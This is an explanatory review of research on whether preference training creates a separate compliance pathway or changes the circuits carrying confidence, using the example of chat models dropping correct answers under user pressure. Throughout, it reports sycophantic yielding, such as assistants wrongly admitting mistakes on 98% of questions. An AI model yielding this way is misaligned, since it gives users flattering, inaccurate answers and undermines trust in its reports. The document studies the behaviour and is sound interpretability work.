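# Does RLHF Add a Separate Compliance Pathway or Change the Circuits That Carry Confidence?

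## The question and the terms it depends on

Chat assistants sometimes give up a correct answer because a user disagrees with it. Suppose a user asks a chat model for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user insists, without giving a reason, that the capital is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. Most researchers call this sycophancy, a word that also covers flattery and agreement with a user's opinions. Yielding is a narrower term that means giving up a correct answer after a user's claim or objection.

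Many researchers trace yielding to preference training, a late stage in which developers train a model on judgements about which of two responses is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). What this training does inside the network is an open question, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. There are three competing accounts, all concerning circuits, which are sets of network components and connections that together carry out a computation.

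On the separate-pathway account, preference training adds components or connections that respond to the user's disagreement and push the answer toward Sydney, but leaves the circuits that carry the model's confidence in Canberra unchanged. If a researcher could remove the additions, the model would go back to answering Canberra and nothing else would change.

On the shared-change account, preference training alters representations that carry both confidence and yielding, so there is no separate compliance pathway to remove. The user's objection lowers the model's internal confidence that the answer is Canberra. Any change that stops the yielding is therefore likely to disturb the confidence as well.

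On the rerouting account, the network still represents Canberra as right, or Sydney as wrong, even while it writes "Sydney". Training has changed how strongly that signal affects the answer. Pandey (2026) defends a version of this view in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, reporting that in twelve open models, the same few components carry a "this statement is wrong" signal both when the model judges a claim alone and when a user insists on the claim. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, likewise conclude that post-training changes when and how strongly a model uses a circuit it already had.

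Different accounts could be correct for different models or different kinds of pressure.

### What preference training optimises

A developer first trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, and any later training is called post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. SFT gives the model examples to imitate, but no comparisons between better and worse responses.

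Preference training supplies the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe before proposing a shorter one. Human labellers see two responses to the same prompt $x$ and choose one. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The developer then trains a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives any response $y$ a single score. A common assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

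$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. This probability is 50% when the two responses have equal scores and about 88% when $y_w$ scores 2 points higher. The developer chooses $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

RLHF then trains the chat model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started:

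$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of training prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over responses has drifted from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. *How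 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses $\beta$ the opposite way, so that a larger value means stronger optimisation. Because a model produces text in discrete steps, developers usually pursue this objective with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible solution to the RLHF objective has a simple form, in which the reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly:

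$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l) \sim \mathcal{C}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The score $s_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when the model assigns a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it assigns a lower one. $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of labelled comparisons, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

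At the optimum of the same solution, the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. Suppose that in the Canberra exchange the SFT model favours standing by Canberra over conceding Sydney by 1.5 in log-odds. If the reward model scores the concession 1 point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the log-odds shift by 2 towards conceding. The trained model then favours conceding by 0.5. Real training only approximates this optimum.

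Both objectives concern the probabilities of responses and contain no term for what happens inside the network. A new pathway, an altered confidence representation and a rerouted signal would therefore satisfy them equally well if they produced the same outputs. Distinguishing between these three accounts requires measurements inside the network.

Researchers also use "RLHF" loosely, often to mean DPO or everything after pretraining. Strictly, the term means training with a reward model and reinforcement learning, but most studies of open models test something else. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three model families with public training checkpoints. Two of them, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, use DPO followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, replaces human preference. The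 third, SmolLM3, uses a relative of DPO called APO. Other studies compare a base model with the chat model that a company released, so they test all of the company's post-training, including SFT. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured sycophancy on released models.

### Why RLHF became the suspect

The suspicion goes back to work on an earlier generation of assistants. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models questions in which users introduced themselves and their views, and found that the models tended to repeat those views back. They suggested that flaws in human preference judgements might be the cause. But according to the summary of their measurements in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues,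 2026), large pretrained models already agreed with the user's opinion, and RLHF neither added to that tendency nor removed it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often dropped correct answers, even when they had stated high confidence in them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

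The researchers then looked for a cause in the preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also tended to choose truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

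Optimising against such preferences had mixed results. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, but two forms decreased when the researchers instead drew several responses from a model and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues inferred that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. They concluded that human preferences were likely to be part of the cause, but later papers often left out "part of" when they repeated this conclusion.

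Shapira and colleagues have since shown that, in general, optimisation should increase sycophancy when agreeing responses are over-represented among those that earn high reward. To see how often that happens, they took prompts in which the user states or implies something false, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Selecting for reward increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

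Preference training can increase yielding through a known mechanism, and the same mechanism can also reduce it. But the mechanism doesn't show where yielding begins. Yang and colleagues complain that researchers usually blame preference training but rarely test it against earlier stages of training. Work that does so suggests that yielding has more than one origin.

### Yielding, compliance and four kinds of confidence

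Yielding is reasonable when the user offers evidence, such as an atlas, or when the model barely preferred Canberra in the first place. Compliance is yielding that neither new evidence nor low confidence explains. Yao and colleagues test for it by checking whether a model gives up answers it is confident in as readily as answers it is unsure of. If it does, its confidence is not governing the response.

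Compliance is therefore what is left after accounting for evidence and confidence, so a poor measure of confidence will make ordinary doubt look like compliance. This matters because researchers use "confidence" for at least four different things.

The simplest is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, which one can read directly from its output. For questions about yielding, a comparison is more useful. Yao and colleagues take the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, before any pressure. Call this the lead. The push is how much of the lead the user's claim removes:

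$$\text{lead} = \log p_0(\text{own}) - \log p_0(\text{suggested})$$

$$\text{push} = \text{lead} - \big[\log p_1(\text{own}) - \log p_1(\text{suggested})\big]$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before the claim and $p_1$ the probability after it. If the model gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.05, the lead is about 2.9. If the user's claim changes these to 0.40 and 0.55, the push is about 3.2 and the answer flips. A push of 1.5 would not have flipped this answer, but it would flip one that began at 0.60 against 0.30, where the lead is only 0.7. A model can therefore yield less often only because its leads are larger, even though the user's claims push it just as far.

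Internal confidence is a signal in the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that predicts how firmly the model holds an answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The two overlap only partly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used activations from Gemma 3 27B just before it answered to predict both its stated confidence and a calibrated confidence score. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the calibrated score, and the two predictions were largely independent. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that activations just after the answer explain variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities do not. A model that says it is unsure after a user objects may therefore still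 have a strong internal confidence signal, which a study that measured only stated confidence would miss.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy over many questions. When a well-calibrated model has 80% confidence in each of a set of answers, about 80% of them are right. Confidence can mean the probabilities the model assigns to its answers or the confidence it states, and studies disagree on which is better calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes poor calibration in stated confidence to a failure to read out an accuracy signal that the network already contains. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which measure is better calibrated can depend on the method of comparison, even for identical answers.

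A model's leads can grow while its calibration gets worse. If training doubled every lead, the model would give the same answers, but its probabilities would move closer to 0 and 1, which would change its calibration. It would also yield less often to a push of any fixed size. Evidence that preference training harms calibration is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has damaged the internal signal.

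### Looking inside the network

Modern chat models are transformers, and their design lets researchers study some of the computation in separate parts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describe the main parts and tools.

For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers.

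Attention heads move information between positions in the text. One head might carry "Sydney" from the user's objection to the position where the model begins its next answer. Each layer has many heads that work in parallel, and researchers can study them one by one.

Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. They transform what is already in the stream, and they often seem to retrieve facts, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

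A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies, such as whether a statement is true. The further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. Many properties fit this description reasonably well, but Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation because some representations are not linear.

Probes are small predictors that researchers fit to a model's activations, as in the Gemma experiment above. A successful probe shows that the information it predicts is present in those activations, but not that the model uses that information to choose its answer.

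Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. If adding a "yielding" direction makes the model abandon the answer "Canberra", the direction has some causal influence, but the intervention may work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If yielding stops, the component contributed to it. An unchanged result is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

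Activation patching is more selective than ablation, since it replaces activations with ones from another run of the same model. In the Canberra case, a researcher runs the model without the objection and saves its activations, then runs it with the objection and overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If the answer returns to Canberra, restoring that output was sufficient on these prompts. The researcher can also copy the component's output from the run with the objection into the run without it. If that breaks the answer, the original output was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. When either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing. Patching one place at a time can also miss effects that depend on several places together, as *What Can Activation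 Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows mathematically for simplified cases.

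## What evidence would distinguish a separate pathway from a changed shared one

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's outputs before and after a user disagrees. These can distinguish some descriptions of yielding from others, but outputs alone cannot show which of the three accounts is correct.

### What outputs can show

Suppose a model answers five questions correctly, with leads of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 logits. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The table shows hypothetical final leads after three kinds of pressure. A negative final lead means the answer has flipped.

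| Lead before the claim | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final lead after a constant push of 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Final lead after a constant push of 9 | −8 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 5 of 5 |
| Final lead after an override | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 of 5 |
| Push under the override | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | |

An override here is a mechanism that sets every final lead to −1, whatever the starting lead. An override and a constant push of 9 both flip all five answers, so flip rates can't distinguish them. They differ in the size of the push, which stays at 9 in the constant case but rises with the starting lead, from 2 to 9, under the override.

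Comparing raw pushes between checkpoints can be misleading, because training can change the scale of all the logits. If training doubled every logit in the example, the leads would become 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16, and a push of 3 would become 6. The same two answers would flip, so the model would be no easier to persuade despite the larger push. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, therefore also divide each push by the standard deviation of the model's own leads, which was 3.9 times as large in their instruction-tuned models as in the base models.

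Models also change their answers when nobody has objected. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* supplied the model's first verdict and followed it with either an objection or a neutral remark. After the neutral remark, OLMo-3 7B at the end of its first pretraining stage abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 0.46. A study without the neutral remark as a control would count much of that instability as yielding to the objection.

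Even a well-measured override does not show which components caused it. A final lead of −1 on every question could come from an added pathway, a collapse in the representation that favoured Canberra, or later layers that stopped reading that representation.

### Five tests inside the network

The accounts do make different predictions about the network's internals.

| Test | Separate pathway | Shared change | Rerouting |
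|---|---|---|---|
| Does the component behind yielding already work in the base model? | No | Yes, but training changes how it represents confidence | Yes, and it carries the same signal, with a different effect on the answer |
| Can a researcher disable yielding and confidence separately? | Yes, either one without the other | No, each intervention disturbs both | Only in part: changing the link to the answer spares the signal, but removing the signal changes the push |
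| Do activations or weights carry yielding from one checkpoint to another? | Yes, the added parts carry it and leave confidence alone | Yes, and the altered confidence comes too | The parts that read the signal carry it, but the signal alone does not |
| What happens to internal confidence while the model yields? | It holds | It falls | It holds |
| Where did the weights change? | In parts that do not carry confidence | In parts that write the confidence representation | In parts that read the signal and pass it to the answer |

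If a model stays internally confident in its answer even as it yields to the user, that counts against a shared change but fits both the separate-pathway and rerouting accounts. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to test whether the push toward yielding depends on the original confidence signal. If rerouting is right, weakening the model's confidence would change the push. If the pathway is separate, the push would stay the same, though the model would switch answers more often because its original answer would have a smaller lead.

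### Looking for the component in the base model

If preference training adds a separate compliance pathway, the base model should lack it. This is hard to check because many base models yield to misleading cues too rarely to study. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave base and chat models questions with these cues, such as a user's suggested answer or a set of wrongly answered examples. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched from a correct answer to the cued one 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the chat version. Eleven cases are too few to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to yielding.

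The researchers worked around this by labeling each prompt according to whether the chat model had flipped or resisted. They then ran the base model on the same prompts and looked for a direction in its activations that separated the two groups. Some separation is likely in any case, because the questions on which the chat model flips may be harder, so they repeated the analysis with the cues removed and subtracted the result.

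Gupta and colleagues scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one. Guessing gives 0.5. In four of the five base models, the cue added only 0.01 to 0.09 to this score. They conclude that alignment tuning largely shapes the susceptibility, although some of it is present beforehand.

That conclusion is weaker for yielding to a user's suggested answer, where the base models' gain was 0.17, compared with an average of 0.03 for five other cues. The chat models' reported gain of 0.20 to 0.31 was measured against random directions, not against the same prompts without cues, so it is not directly comparable with the base models' gains. The fifth base model, Qwen2.5-7B, flipped more often than its chat version.

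A base model may also fail to show a behaviour because it cannot follow the format of the test, so a component can seem absent when the test has only failed to activate it. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo-2 base model out of their conversational experiment because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

### Disabling yielding and confidence separately

The second test uses reasoning from neuropsychology. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives the standard example of two patients with reading problems. One could read all regular and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words, while the other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate modules.

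Half of the pattern alone is much weaker evidence of separate pathways. Suppose a single signal, with a strength of 10, supports both confidence and resistance to the user. A probe can detect the signal at any strength above 3, but the model needs a strength of at least 7 to resist the user. An intervention that cuts the strength to 5 would make the model yield and leave its confidence apparently intact, even though confidence and resistance depend on the same signal.

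The choice of outcome also matters, because accuracy is a poor substitute for confidence. Pandey silenced a set of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and found that yielding rose sharply while factual accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the heads affect yielding more than accuracy, but confidence could still have fallen. If the top answer's lead over the runner-up fell from 4 logits to 1 on every question, accuracy would stay the same, but a push of 3 logits toward the runner-up would now flip answers that it could not flip before.

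Opposite effects from two interventions are better evidence, though a single resource can sometimes produce them too. If two tasks need the resource in different amounts, a light lesion might harm task 1 more than task 2, and a heavy lesion might do the reverse. Bullinaria's discussion suggests a stricter criterion, which compares the interventions on each task. Confidence should be in better condition after the first intervention than after the second, and yielding should be in better condition after the second than after the first. A single resource cannot produce this pattern if more of it never hurts either task, because the lighter lesion would then leave both tasks at least as well off as the heavier one.

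Networks can meet even this criterion without a module for each task. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut built in 1995 to read concrete and abstract words. Concrete words had more features of meaning and made better use of one set of connections, so they depended less on the other. Damaging the first set mainly hurt concrete words, and damaging the second mainly hurt abstract words, but both sets served both kinds of word. Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Excluding artefacts such as very small networks and differences in how often the network saw each item, Bullinaria maintains that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations.

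Chance is another source of apparent dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports dissociations in a network with one route and one mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a normal distribution of performance. The same problem could arise if a researcher ablated a thousand attention heads and reported the two with the most opposite effects. Repeating the ablations on new prompts would help rule out chance.

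*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with different kinds of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The sets for Broca-like and Wernicke-like answers shared many heads. Overlap does not prove a shared representation because, as Pandey points out, the same heads can write in different directions for different tasks.

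### What ablation can hide or break

One problem with ablation is that other components can compensate for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer often caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads, though the amount of compensation varied.

Something similar seems to have hidden the role of Pandey's shared heads in larger models. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages changed yielding in Mistral-7B, but the same ablation was uninformative at 70 billion parameters. However, removing the yielding direction from the whole residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B raised yielding by 27 percentage points. Pandey attributes this difference to larger models spreading the signal over more components.

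Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is not a response to damage at all. They asked four chat models whether statements were true, found the one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, and varied the strength of those neurons' signal in steps. They call this strength the dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later component to the correct verdict was close to a straight line:

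$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and $\gamma$ is its fixed response to the signal. A component with an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, so it works against the correct verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes +1. It then looks like a backup that has switched on, but its response to the signal has not changed. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those worked against the signal in this way.

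Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average change its activation by different amounts, and those amounts depend on the prompt and the model. If the same ablation reduces yielding more in the checkpoint after DPO than in the one before it, the neuron may have become more important, or the ablation may have changed its activation more. Measuring the effect of several sizes of activation change, matched across the two checkpoints, would distinguish these explanations.

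Ablation can also put a model into states unlike any it saw in training, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) notes. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), removing a core set of parameters made the models so much worse at predicting text that the researchers could not rule out general corruption as a partial cause of their result, even after comparing the damage with random ablations. They recommend also varying how much of the model is removed and comparing different ablations that harm language modelling equally. A study of yielding needs the same controls, because a badly damaged model may agree with the user, or fail to, for reasons unrelated to confidence.

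### Moving activations or weights between checkpoints

A researcher can copy a component's activations or weights from a checkpoint that yields into one that doesn't, instead of removing the component. If the second checkpoint starts to yield and its confidence stays the same, that supports the separate-pathway account.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on factual knowledge in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They took activations from one model as it processed a true statement, inserted them into another model as it processed a matching false one, and checked whether the second model's output moved towards "true". This almost always worked when they moved activations from the base model to the post-trained model, but often failed in the other direction. They infer that the old representations still function after post-training, but that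 post-training also develops new ones.

For yielding, a failed transfer would be hard to interpret because both accounts predict it. The post-trained activations might contain something new that the base model cannot use, as the separate-pathway account predicts, or the base model might lack the changed later components that use the signal, as rerouting predicts. Copying the weights of those components into the base model as well would help to tell the two accounts apart.

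A successful patch can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that replacing only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions can change the output as expected by activating a dormant parallel pathway, even when the information the researcher meant to change has no causal connection to the output. This is a particular danger here because the patch itself could activate the compliance pathway that the researcher then reports finding.

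Another tempting argument starts from the fact that one can split a chat model into an old part and a new part. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, write what each layer adds to the residual stream as

$$f_{\text{chat}}(x,l) = f_{\text{base}}(x,l) + \big[f_{\text{chat}}(x,l) - f_{\text{base}}(x,l)\big]$$

where $x$ is the state of the stream at layer $l$. The bracket is the contribution of fine-tuning, and changing its size changes behaviour. In Llama 2 13B, increasing it by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. But the equation is true of any two networks with the same layout, including a pair in which training has altered every shared circuit. The split is a useful way to measure how much fine-tuning matters for a given response, and it gives no support to the separate-pathway account.

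All of these comparisons depend on which checkpoints one uses, since the difference between a base model and a chat model also includes the effects of SFT. When Yang and colleagues argued against OLMo 3's correct answers, the base model yielded 78.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% after SFT and 63.8% after DPO. Someone who compared only the base model with the DPO checkpoint would conclude that preference training reduced yielding by almost 15 points, when the DPO stage itself raised it by about 3. Across three tests of sycophancy and three model families, the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoints' scores.

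The checkpoints should also come from one lineage, meaning one continuous sequence of training stages. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* tried to predict which questions would make the released Tülu-3 8B yield. After controlling for how a model responds without pressure, the paper found that using Tülu's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19%. The comparison that best fits the question is therefore between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained checkpoint that immediately follows it, though even these differ in training data as well as training objective.

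### Reading confidence while the model yields

The fourth test is whether a probe can still find the model's confidence in Canberra when the model is about to write "Sydney". Finding a general truth signal intact would not show that the signal influenced the answer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found directions that separated true from false statements across many subjects. Yet steering Llama-3.1-8B along such a general direction made it slightly worse at favouring correct answers to factual questions, while most directions specific to one subject made it slightly better.

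A fall in a probe's reading is ambiguous too. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on cases where the model changed its answer to suit the user. The probes did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the types of case together worked well, so the information about truth was still there, and the first probes had used the wrong directions. A fall in a probe's reading is evidence of lost confidence only if the reading of a probe trained on examples of yielding also falls.

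Timing matters for the same reason. Once a network has settled on "Sydney", its later layers may represent Sydney as the answer whatever caused the change, so a drop in confidence that appears only there could be a result of yielding. The evidence supports the shared-change account only if the drop comes before the network settles on "Sydney" and restoring the earlier confidence brings back "Canberra".

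### Locating the weight changes

The difference between the weights of two consecutive checkpoints is easy to measure, but its size is a poor guide to its importance. Many small changes can add up to a large effect. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO reduced toxic text by adding offsets across the network that bypassed the components promoting it rather than removing them. Large changes can also have no visible effect. Nuti and colleagues note that fine-tuning can considerably alter a network's intermediate states without changing its next-token predictions.

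Unchanged weights also don't guarantee an unchanged computation. If training alters an early layer, a later head with the same weights receives different inputs and may produce different outputs. The weight comparison is therefore most useful for choosing what to test. A researcher can restore one group of weights to their values before preference training, leave the rest alone, and measure the push and the internal confidence again. If restoring weights outside the confidence circuit removes the added push but leaves the confidence signal the same, a change to the shared circuit becomes hard to defend as the explanation. The researcher would still need to check whether those weights act on the old signal, which would suggest rerouting, or work without it, which would suggest an added pathway.

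## How fine-tuning changed known circuits for entity tracking, arithmetic and toxic text

Most circuit studies of fine-tuning concern behaviours other than yielding. In several of these, researchers identified which parts of the base model did a task, so they could check whether training reused those parts, added to them or worked around them. Only the two studies on toxic text used preference training, but the group as a whole shows what added and reused mechanisms look like and why they are hard to tell apart.

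### A removable wrapper over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or changes how it uses old ones. They worked with small transformers whose skills they controlled. In one experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some fine-tuning runs, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1.

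The model took the shortcut when its pretraining had included very few requests to count b. It did well on new strings with the same pattern and badly on strings without it. It stopped counting a correctly and seemed to have lost the old skill. But when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the model regained that skill and got worse at the new one. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations.

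Jain and colleagues call this kind of small, localised addition a wrapper. If $f$ is the old skill and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$. In this example, $f$ counts the occurrences of *a* and $g$ adds 1.

A wrapper resembles a separate pathway because a researcher can remove it and restore the old behaviour. However, it takes the old skill's output as its input, so if damage to $f$ made the model count 3 instead of 5, the fine-tuned answer would change from 6 to 4. A wrapper that caused yielding would likewise take the signal for Canberra as input and overturn it, which is a form of rerouting. Removing either this wrapper or a separate pathway would restore "Canberra" and leave confidence unchanged. Finding a few neurons whose removal stops yielding would therefore not show which account is right.

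Jain and colleagues found similar persistence in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Under one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 training steps. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31%. In the counting task, however, a higher learning rate sometimes made the original count harder to recover. The models were small, and the researchers did not use preference training.

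### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a similar question in the language model Llama-7B. They tested entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts about the things a text mentions. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, for example an apple in Box F and a map in Box Q, and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

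To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends to another. They paired each prompt with a scrambled version that had different objects, boxes and questions. While the model processed the original prompt, they replaced the signal along one path with the signal from the scrambled run, and scored the effect on the probability of the correct word:

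$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the probability of "apple" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the score is −0.5. The researchers first selected the attention heads with the most negative scores for their direct effect on the output, then worked backwards to the heads that fed them. They found 90 heads this way, and dropping those that contributed little left a circuit of 72 heads in four groups.

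The first group has 5 heads and seems to gather information about the structure of the text, although its exact role is unclear. Another 20 heads detect the correct object's position in the list, and 7 pass this position to the end of the prompt. The last 40 use the position to find the object and copy its name into the answer.

The evidence that some heads carry position came from copying their activations between prompts with different objects and boxes. Suppose the original prompt asks about the second box and the other prompt asks about the third. When the researchers copied these heads' activations from the other prompt into the original run, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt, which combines the other prompt's position with the original prompt's object.

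Prakash and colleagues then tested the circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was trained on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were trained on arithmetic. Goat-7B used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, while FLoat-7B's training changed the weights themselves. To run a circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average and left all the MLP layers in place. The table shows the share of correct answers.

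| Model | Full model | Llama-7B circuit alone | Goat-7B circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The original 72 heads recovered at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero. The groups of heads also kept their roles. The fine-tuned models therefore still used the old circuit, but in the two arithmetic models it no longer accounted for all of the accuracy.

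When the researchers searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads in each, which they describe as approximately containing the original Llama-7B circuit. They infer that fine-tuning added components, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The searches started from 200 heads in these models and from 90 in Llama-7B, so some of the difference in size comes from the search itself. Each larger circuit also shares only 54 of the original 72 heads, counted group by group.

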